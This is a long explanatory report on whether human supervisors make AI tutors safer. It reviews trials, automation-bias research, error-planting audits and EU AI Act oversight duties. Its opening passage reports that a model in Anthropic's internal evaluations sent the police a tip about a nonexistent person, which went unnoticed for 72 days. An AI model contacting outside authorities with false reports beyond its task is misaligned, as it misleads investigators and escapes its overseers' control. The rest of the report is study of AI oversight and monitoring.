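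Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police roughly nine days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the cases identified by then as having minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, mostly because it was labelled as spam. If the police had taken it seriously, detectives could have spent much of those 72 days looking for a person who didn't exist. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its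 monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

We can't infer from one case how long detection usually takes, and undetected cases don't appear in any company's report. But a consumer whose agent sent the same tip would probably have taken longer than Anthropic to find out. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police couldn't have written back, and the consumer would have had to read through the agent's log to discover the tip.

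## Is a supervised AI tutor safer or better than one working alone?

A supervisor who misses most errors may still be better than none. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign students to use the same AI tutor with or without a supervisor. They would then compare how many errors reached each group, how many students were harmed and how much the students learned. Nobody appears to have published a trial that measured all three.

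In the LearnLM trial, students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with human tutors. But human tutors supervised every AI session, so the trial can't show whether students would have done equally well, better or worse with LearnLM alone. Eedi's second trial has the same limitation, since a person reviews every message in both of its AI groups. The FeedbackWriter and Tutor CoPilot trials compared people who had AI help with people who had none. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) notes that most research on people working with AI makes this comparison, which measures how much the AI helps the person but can't show whether the person improves on the AI working alone.

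Errors are the easiest of the three outcomes to study, because independent reviewers can count them in both the stored drafts and the messages that tutors sent. Measuring learning requires a trial, because changing one message alters the rest of the conversation.

Serious harm is much harder to study because it is rare. Suppose an AI tutor working alone sends a dangerous message in one of every 10,000 chats, and supervision halves that rate. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 470,000 chats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The LearnLM trial had roughly 450 supervised chats.

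### Trials that come close

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors working alone. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, were preparing for questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. Each spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a 27-question test before and after. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is one and a half to two more correct answers. Those with a human tutor improved by 0.6 points more than those with an AI tutor, a difference small enough to count as equivalent under the study's statistical test.

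Supervised LearnLM also did about as well as human tutors, but comparing the two studies doesn't establish whether supervision helps, because they had different students, subjects, AI models and tests. Northcutt and colleagues also excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs, and a supervisor might have helped most in those sessions.

The two trials of an AI reading tutor mentioned earlier did compare the same AI with and without a person. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, randomly assigned children to use the tutor alone or in small groups with a human helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other. They talked with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, which left about 15 minutes of a session for the AI instead of 30. They didn't teach reading,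 and their job did not include checking the AI's output.

Even so, children with a helper used the AI tutor for one to four minutes more per week and read 71% to 80% more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve. The extra practice totaled only about 22 minutes over the study in one district and 98 in the other, while the provider recommends at least 30 minutes a week.

A study of older students found larger gains, but its design was weaker. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) followed 635 students at a US middle school who practised mathematics on IXL, a program that adapts its questions to each student but isn't a chatbot. The students had no human tutors in the autumn. In the spring, university students tutored them by video twice a week. The analysis focused on 287 students near the middle of their grade.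 They practised for 25% longer in the spring than in the autumn and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their growth on a standardised test, measured against the national norm for their grade, rose by 61 percentage points.

Across all students with test scores, growth rose by only 26 points, which could be due to chance. Every student got human help in the spring, so anything else that changed between the terms could also explain part of the gain. In the spring, the average score rose by 13 points in grade 5, where 4 is typical, but by only 3 points in grade 6, where 4 is typical, and in grade 7, where 3 is typical.

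### Catching errors or keeping students at work?

The people in these studies mainly motivated students and helped them when they were stuck. Catching factual errors may not do much for average learning, because few came up. The tutors supervising LearnLM corrected five known factual errors, or about one in every 90 chats. Even if each of those errors would have made a student fail the next question, correcting them all would raise the success rate by only about one percentage point. If supervised LearnLM teaches better than LearnLM alone, most of the benefit probably comes from something else, such as better pacing.

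NSSA's review of August 2026, by researchers at Stanford's SCALE Initiative, also emphasises relationships and engagement. It rates four kinds of tutoring:

| Who does the tutoring | Evidence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A person, without AI in the session | Robust | High |
| A person, with AI support behind the scenes | Emerging | Potentially equal to or better than a person without AI |
| An AI, with a person who oversees and steps in | Emerging | Depends on how schools implement it |
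| An AI alone | Emerging | Unknown |

Of the arrangements that use AI, the review therefore favours those in which AI supports a human tutor. But the others are not necessarily worse just because their effects are unknown, and *StudentBench* came out a month after the review. That study tested a single hour with college-age students, so it leaves open whether children would keep using an AI tutor for months.

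In one study from the review, only 5% of 181,000 students with access to a mathematics program used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use. A teacher who gets the whole class to log on may therefore do more for learning than one who carefully reads the chats of the few who do.

The review is less convincing about how oversight affects teaching. It credits human oversight with keeping AI-led sessions aligned with the curriculum, citing the LearnLM trial. But LearnLM's instructions already included the topic of each chat, so it might have stayed on topic without a supervisor.

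Keeping students working is a good reason to pay for a person, but it is a different job from checking the AI. A helper who never reads the chats could get students to practice much more and still miss every dangerous message. So a company that shows better test scores with a human present hasn't shown that the human makes the AI safer.

### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments outside tutoring that measured a person, an AI and the two together on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a tutor does when approving a draft.

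On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (+0.19), though that gain could be chance. Tutoring includes both kinds of task, because a supervisor chooses whether to approve a draft and creates text when rewriting it.

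It also mattered who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, combining them gave a gain of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person led to a loss of 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the same screen layout, pool of participants and AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
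| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, human involvement reduced the number of correct answers by four in every 100. People must have rejected the AI's right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a tutor's judgement should help most on things that tutors understand better than the AI, such as whether a student is fed up, and least on calculations.

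These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so it might have been fading, but newer evidence suggests otherwise. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

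Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. People also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that this division caused the improvement. In a school, the AI might explain fractions while a person keeps students motivated.

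Averages like these say little about rare disasters. A supervisor who slightly lowers the quality of ordinary replies could still be worth having if they stop the one message that endangers a child. For ordinary errors, though, a supervisor's own mistakes count against them:

errors delivered = error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − error rate) × share of good drafts spoiled

Suppose an AI tutor makes an error in 1% of drafts and the supervisor catches half of those errors. That removes five errors per 1,000 drafts, but the supervisor would cancel the benefit by adding mistakes to five good drafts. LearnLM's tutors changed about a quarter of all drafts, so at that rate, one mistake in every 50 changes would cancel it. If the AI's error rate were 0.14%, which is LearnLM's rate if its tutors missed nothing, one mistake in every 370 changes would be enough. The published audit counted mistakes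 in LearnLM's drafts but not in the tutors' rewrites, so it can't show how close the tutors came to either figure.

Tutors can also do harm without writing anything false. A tutor who feels sorry for a frustrated student may replace a good hint with the answer. The student will probably be grateful, but may learn less.

### Limits set in advance

The best evidence that easy answers can harm learning comes from a trial that varied a chatbot's design. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 at a large Turkish high school. The randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

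After a lesson from their teacher, some students practised without AI. Others had an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers. The rest had a version with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. A teacher hired by the researchers had designed its prompts around common mistakes, according to *AI at School*. All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, shown here with the group without AI set to 100:

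| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 227 | About 100 |

The unrestricted chatbot made students look better during practice while they learned less. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper, suggests that students tried to use it as a "crutch". A supervisor who checked only for errors could have approved a correct solution every time and missed this harm. A teacher watching a dashboard of correct answers might even have thought the class was doing unusually well.

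The teacher's limits on the AI tutor largely prevented the harm without anyone having to notice it, but they didn't make students learn more than they would have without AI. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected the limited version to do better than no AI (*High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*).

A later trial, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, suggests that design can also produce gains. All the students used an AI tutor. One group worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty for the other. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, with no extra work for teachers.

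Neither trial compared design with supervision directly, and the first used a now-old model in a single school. But the results make it hard to attribute a supervised product's benefits to the human supervisor. If a company adds hint-only instructions and a monitoring teacher at the same time, the instructions may produce all of the improvement. A fair test of supervision would give two groups the same well-designed tutor and supervise its use in only one.

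Limits set in advance cover only the situations the designer thought of. If a student suddenly writes about being abused at home, an instruction to withhold answers doesn't help, and someone still has to respond.

### What teachers know that the AI doesn't

Teachers can also check AI material before a lesson, when no student is waiting for a reply. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the seven teachers mentioned earlier, who used ChatGPT to rewrite mathematics problems around their students' interests. The teachers produced 143 problems for 521 seventh-graders. They sent 415 follow-up prompts after their first request for each problem, or about three per problem.

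Many of those prompts dealt with faults that checking the arithmetic would miss. ChatGPT wrote a shopping problem about curtain rods, and the teacher asked for something a 12-year-old might buy. When it changed a plane to a car in another problem, the car's speed was above the legal limit. Another problem involved half a coin. One teacher asked for a different internet celebrity with "no PR issues". In Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (2026), the chatbot suggested teaching radius and diameter with Minecraft, a game made of square blocks.

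This is the best case for a teacher in the loop. Teachers know what their students buy, watch and find embarrassing, and they can judge whether a problem makes sense in those students' lives. If the pattern in the hotel and bird experiments holds, their involvement should help here. It also takes far less work per student than reading chats. Each teacher in the study had about 74 students on average, so one correction could benefit dozens.

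But the teachers' involvement had a drawback besides the time it took. They chose topics for a whole class, such as food or sports, while students often wanted a particular game, singer or brand. Students rated how interesting the problems were and how well they matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.5, and just over half of the ratings were a 1 or a 2. An AI that asked each student directly could choose much more specific topics, but without a teacher checking its problems, it could also send students unsuitable ones.

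The study had no comparison group that received unedited ChatGPT problems, so it can't show whether the teachers' changes helped overall. The teachers used GPT-4o, and a current model might need fewer corrections. Walkington and colleagues cite research in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in problems written by language models, so teachers who know what suits their class may still miss errors.

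They describe two compromises. Students could tell the AI what they like, and the teacher could review the problems it writes for them. Or teachers could supply instructions, examples and feedback in advance, and let the AI write for students directly. With the first, a teacher with 74 students might have to check 74 versions of each problem. The second takes much less of the teacher's time, but nobody would see a mistake like the half coin until a student was working on the problem.

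## What makes supervision work better, and how can a claim of it be tested?

Telling supervisors to be careful achieves little, so most attempts to improve supervision change the task instead. Researchers have tried the main remedies on airport screeners, volunteers in flight simulators and people searching for letters on a screen, but seldom on people supervising an AI tutor.

### Sending only some drafts to a person

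A company can have software send risky or doubtful drafts to a human tutor and the rest straight to students. The tutor then has less to read, and errors are more common among the drafts they see.

Suppose an AI tutor writes 1,000 drafts, ten of which contain an error. The software sends 100 drafts to a human tutor, including eight of the ten with errors, so errors make up 8% of what the human reads instead of 1%. If the human catches 70% of them, five or six errors never reach a student. A human who skimmed all 1,000 drafts and caught 40% of the errors would stop four. But if the software had sent only five of the ten, the human would stop three or four, slightly fewer on average than by skimming everything.

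The remedy therefore depends on how well the software recognises a doubtful draft. It can't rely on the AI tutor alone to flag one, because the models tested in *Humanity's First Exam* signalled doubt in only a minority of their failures.

School dashboards already support selective review by flagging chats, and Eedi plans to move in this direction. The Lumilo trial showed that directing a teacher's attention can improve learning, but nobody appears to have compared how many of an AI tutor's errors reach students under selective review and under full review.

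### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People might defer to an AI less if they had to think for themselves first. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before deciding, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" in a hospital. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

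Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
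| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better. The three steps didn't differ significantly in effect, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay. In another version, showing participants a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

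Over all the meals, the forcing steps brought no gain. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap could be chance. If it is real, and a more reliable AI got only 10 of 1,000 drafts wrong, the same effects would add about two right answers where the AI was wrong and lose about 50 where it was right. Qualified tutors would probably reject far fewer good drafts than that, but a step that helps with a poor AI may not be worth using with a good one.

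People also tended to like and trust the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong, so a company that asks its tutors which screen they prefer could end up with the less safe one. The benefit also varied between people. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse.

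Tutoria and Tutor CoPilot both contain something like a forcing step. In Tutoria, teachers judge the answer before the model drafts feedback, and in Tutor CoPilot, tutors must ask for suggestions. Neither study compared the system with a version without the step.

In a live chat, a tutor who had to write a full reply before seeing the AI's draft would save no time. Instead, the tutor could be required to click on the answer the student chose before the draft appears. That takes a second or two and makes the tutor look at the one fact needed to catch a misquoted answer. Simply making the tutor wait seems less promising for rare errors, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which people who had to wait before responding still missed rare targets.

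### Planting known errors

To keep screeners alert, airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it added the item. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and each screener gets a score. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many European airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

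Planted targets can improve detection of real ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for two rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary displays, the students found 74.4% of the real targets, up from 68.7%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

But in another experiment the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and detection of the other didn't improve. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make people search more of the display, which may explain the result. A company that plants only wrong sums therefore can't expect its tutors to get better at noticing a bad reply to a message about self-harm.

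Planting targets may also make people more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at telling good from bad. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested two ways of checking simulated scans. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. In the other experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear with planting and 13.5 seconds without it.

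For a tutoring company, more false alarms mean that tutors hold back or rewrite more good drafts. That may be worthwhile to catch dangerous replies, but not to catch stray emojis.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) describes how a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, leads people to expect more targets afterwards. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, this effect fades within a few dozen images. A tutor approving five drafts a minute would get through that many drafts in about ten minutes, so a company should spread planted errors through the shift instead of putting them all in a warm-up.

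Scores on planted items can show who is better at finding real ones, but they can also overstate how many real ones people find. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones.

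Planted images may be too easy to spot because some look fake and some may have become familiar. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and estimated that 34% of those used at the airport showed an unrealistic scene or a visible flaw, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Buser and colleagues found that scores rose over the four years, but could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the pictures.

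Planting errors in an AI tutor's drafts would face the same problems, and no tutoring company appears to have published a trial of it. The experiments with doctors and coding agents show that the technique works with text. It adds little reading time, since planting errors in 2% of drafts gives tutors at most 2% more to check. Most of the work is in writing errors that look like the AI's own.

### Practice

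Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they noticed significantly more of its failures than participants who had not had a turn. Monitoring improved both in the group where everyone was given a turn and in the group where only those who had monitored poorly were given one.

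In a later work, *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in which people and machines passed tasks back and forth, and found lower workloads and moderate gains in performance and safety.

Tutors in the LearnLM trial had this kind of practice, but the trial had no comparison group without it. At the rates in Google and Eedi's simulation, working without AI for ten minutes in every 90, the schedule used in the flight experiment, would reduce the chats a tutor handles by less than one an hour.

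Ten minutes of practice may restore attention, but keeping up a skill for years takes more. Gan and Gan point to professions that require a minimum amount of practice. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and takes an operating test every year. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

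Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adopt similar rules for people who check automated work. For a tutoring company, that could mean a minimum number of chats each month without AI drafts, a regular test without them, and supervised work for tutors who fall below the standard. The company would also have to record this practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

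A promise to retrain people when something breaks is no substitute for maintaining their skills. Suppose tutors lose 10% of their checking skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. The last decision before the training helps comes three months in, so tutors must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill needed for that decision.

Holding back more drafts is a stopgap. In Gan and Gan's invented example, the least practised staff could raise their detection rate after a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6% by questioning 20% of good work instead of 5%. A tutoring company could plan to have tutors hold anything doubtful whenever the checker is down, and to warn students that replies will be slower.

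### Breaks and lighter loads

Under European rules, airport screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do other work for at least ten minutes, according to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA. The limit fits the classic vigilance experiments.

Studies of people doing realistic screening give it less support. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners worked through a simulated 60-minute shift, some with ten-minute breaks and some without. Performance didn't drop in either group, though the breaks reduced distress. A later trial with security officers, reported in CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, suggests that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration fades. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that doctors' performance in reading mammograms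 mostly improved during a session. One likely reason is that a mammogram, like a tutor's draft, stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it.

Frequent breaks may therefore improve a tutor's comfort more than the catch rate. They could matter more for a teacher or company reviewer watching a live stream of messages.

The evidence is stronger for reducing the number of things a person does at once, since people in the 1993 flight experiments monitored well when they had no other task. However, if tutors in Google and Eedi's simulation had supervised three chats at a time instead of 3.5, and each chat had taken just as long, they would have finished about 35 chats an hour, the same as without AI. Chats might go faster with fewer open, but a company that limits them to prevent overload could lose much of the saving that led it to use an AI tutor. Nobody appears to have measured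 how the share of AI mistakes a tutor catches changes with the number of open chats.

### A second AI as first reader

A second AI can read every draft before the human tutor does, and boredom won't affect its checking. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which adding human review to an automated check would have blocked almost no additional commands.

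Two checkers help most when they miss different errors. If each misses 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when they miss the same ones. Research on pairs of human readers is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment in which one person tended to miss what the other had missed, while *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites one in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers.

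A person and an AI may differ more than two people do, but Gan and Gan warn that both may rely on the same faulty reference material. If the answer key is wrong, the AI tutor, the second AI and a hurried human tutor may all approve the same wrong explanation.

Supervision may work better when each checker has a different job. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when they divided the types of target between them. In tutoring, a simple program could check facts against the platform's records and catch misquoted answers like those in the LearnLM trial. The human tutor could then concentrate on whether the student is confused or fed up.

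Gan and Gan also describe how to find out whether a person and a checker add to each other. Each takes the same test alone, and then the person takes a fresh one with the checker's help. From the share of errors detected and the share of good work questioned, testers calculate d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. If the two use independent evidence and the person makes full use of the checker's,

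d′² together = d′² of the person + d′² of the checker

In one of their examples, people working alone detect 50% of errors while questioning 5% of good work, which gives a d′² of 2.71. The checker adds 6.25, for a total of 8.96, so a person and the checker together should detect about 91% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If they detect only 75%, either both are detecting the same things or the person is deferring to the checker when it is wrong.

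School filters such as MagicSchool's mainly screen what students write. There seems to be no published trial of a second AI that checks an AI tutor's explanations before a human tutor reads them. A good checker might also give human tutors less reason to stay in practice.

### Testing a deployer's claim

Some checks show only that human supervision exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists methods such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future tests will range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether supervision works. An audit with planted errors is one such experiment, and a tutoring company could run it mostly with tools it already has.

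The company should first list which errors count as harmful. For an AI tutor, these might include false explanations, misquoted answers, hints that give the solution away and poor replies to a student in distress. A test with planted errors covers only the kinds someone thought to plant, so the list should draw on real mistakes from the platform's records.

Next, testers plant the errors where the platform can stop them from reaching students. If human tutors approve every draft, the platform can show a tutor an altered version of a real draft. If the tutor approves it, the platform holds it back, reveals the error and asks the tutor to review the original. The student waits a few seconds longer for the response.

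This doesn't work for a teacher with a dashboard, because the AI's replies go straight to students. Instead, staff can pose as students on test accounts, much as airports test security by sending people through with real prohibited items. Parental alerts need to be tested the same way, with accounts linked well in advance. Testers should never plant a bad reply in a real conversation about self-harm.

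Supervisors should know that tests take place but not when, as airport screeners do. Testers should also include ordinary drafts that experts have confirmed to be correct, because otherwise a tutor who rewrote every draft would look like a perfect supervisor.

An error counts as caught only if the supervisor removes it, not if they edit the draft and leave the error in, as several doctors did. Suppose that tutors catch 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. With so few errors, the true catch rate could easily be higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

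(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.4), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval, about 28% to 54%, is wide but enough to refute a claim that tutors catch nearly everything. With 80 of 200 errors caught, it narrows to about 33% to 47%. Both calculations treat each error as an independent test, so the true uncertainty is larger if a few tutors receive most of the errors.

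Planting fifty errors is feasible even for a small company. The LearnLM trial produced 3,617 drafts, and planting errors in 2% of them would have given about 72 tests. Ranking individual tutors takes far more planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that a modestly reliable score required about 100 planted images per screener, and more when most screeners scored above 90%. If tutors resemble screeners, ranking 17 of them would take 1,700 planted errors, which would require 85,000 drafts at the same 2% rate. A company should therefore be slow to punish a tutor who misses three of five planted errors.

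Testers should also record how long each supervisor takes to act. If the AI replies directly to the student, timing should start when the student can first read the message. The calculation must include errors that nobody catches. If a teacher stops 20 of 50 bad replies, typically within 40 seconds, reporting only the 40 seconds would leave out the 30 replies the teacher never acted on.

The planted errors measure how well supervisors check, but not how many real errors get through. To estimate that, independent experts re-read a random sample of messages that supervisors approved. If they read 300 and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate among approved messages is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When the experts find no errors, dividing three by the number of messages read gives the approximate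 upper limit.

This assumes that the re-readers miss nothing. If they notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 2%. Testers can check how many they miss by planting errors in their sample too. At 30 seconds per message, re-reading 300 messages takes two and a half hours, while re-reading all 2,691 drafts that LearnLM's tutors approved unchanged would have taken about 22 hours. A separate sample of edited messages would show how often tutors leave errors in or add their own.

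A limit of 1% may be good enough for small slips in arithmetic, but 300 messages are far too few to check for a dangerous reply that occurs once in 10,000. Planted errors and test accounts are more informative for such rare cases, because testers can create the situation instead of waiting for it.

Finally, the company should repeat the test after some months, and whenever it changes the AI model, because supervisors may have grown complacent, lost skill or improved. Fifty errors per test are too few to detect most changes. Testers need about 80 planted errors per test for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 20%, and about 360 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. They also need new errors each time, since supervisors may remember the old ones. If a second AI normally helps with the checking, it should be switched off for part of the test.

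### What a deployer should publish

A single percentage can hide a lot. If tutors catch 18 of 25 planted spelling mistakes and two of 25 misquoted answers, their overall catch rate is 40%, but for misquoted answers it is 8%. Similarly, if software sends 60% of errors to a person who catches 90% of those, the company could advertise 90%, although supervision stops only 54% of all errors. A deployer that wants people to rely on its supervisors should publish at least these figures:

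| Figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of the AI's messages that a person reads, and whether before or after the student | The company may count every message that someone opened, or could have opened |
| Catch rate for each kind of planted error, with the number planted | Easy, familiar or unrealistic errors make it too high, and so does planting so many that supervisors expect them |
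| Share of correct drafts that supervisors made worse | A low figure may only mean that supervisors rarely change anything |
| Time to act, including the share of errors on which nobody acted | An average over the caught errors alone makes slow or absent supervision look fast |
| Errors found in a random sample of approved messages, with the sample size and the re-readers' own catch rate | A low figure may reflect a good AI and a careless supervisor, and a small sample can easily contain no errors |
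| Intervention rate, with reasons for the changes | Edits to tone can make it high while errors get through |
| Number of chats each supervisor handles at once, at busy times as well as on average | Quiet hours can hide an overloaded afternoon |
| Date of the test, and the AI model and settings used | The company may since have changed the model, the settings or the staff |

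## What does the law require of human oversight, and who answers when it fails?

The EU's AI Act, England's standards for AI in schools and the best-known US school guidance all call for people to oversee AI, at least for some uses. None of them sets a minimum share of AI errors that supervisors must catch, or requires anyone to measure that share. A tutoring company that planted errors to test its supervisors and published the results would be doing more than any of them requires.

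### What providers must build

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

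- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely

This is close to what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective supervisor, with one important difference. An inspector can test a stop button but can't easily inspect awareness. Awareness may not help much anyway, since neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. A provider might try to meet the duty with a warning on the review screen, but a tutor would soon stop noticing it.

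Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act awkwardly assigns the provider the duty to make awareness of automation bias possible, because over-reliance also depends on working conditions that the deployer controls, such as how many chats each tutor handles. They question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself.

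The word "effectively" could matter more than the list. A court might decide that people can't effectively oversee a system if trained supervisors miss most of its errors, and experiments with planted errors would then become legal evidence. No court can have settled this yet, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human in the loop in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even here, the Act sets no standard for how many false matches they must catch.

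### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, such as schools or companies that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

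A school would break these rules if it made a teacher responsible for a system she had no power to override, but it might still comply if a trained teacher with full authority missed nine errors in ten. "Support" could be read to include enough time for oversight, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how much one person may oversee.

The logs could be the most useful part because, if they include the AI's outputs, an investigator could reread a sample of what supervisors approved and estimate how many errors got through. The Act preserves some of the evidence about supervision but does not require anyone to examine it.

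Providers and deployers who break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies, which may include state schools.

### Is an AI tutor high-risk?

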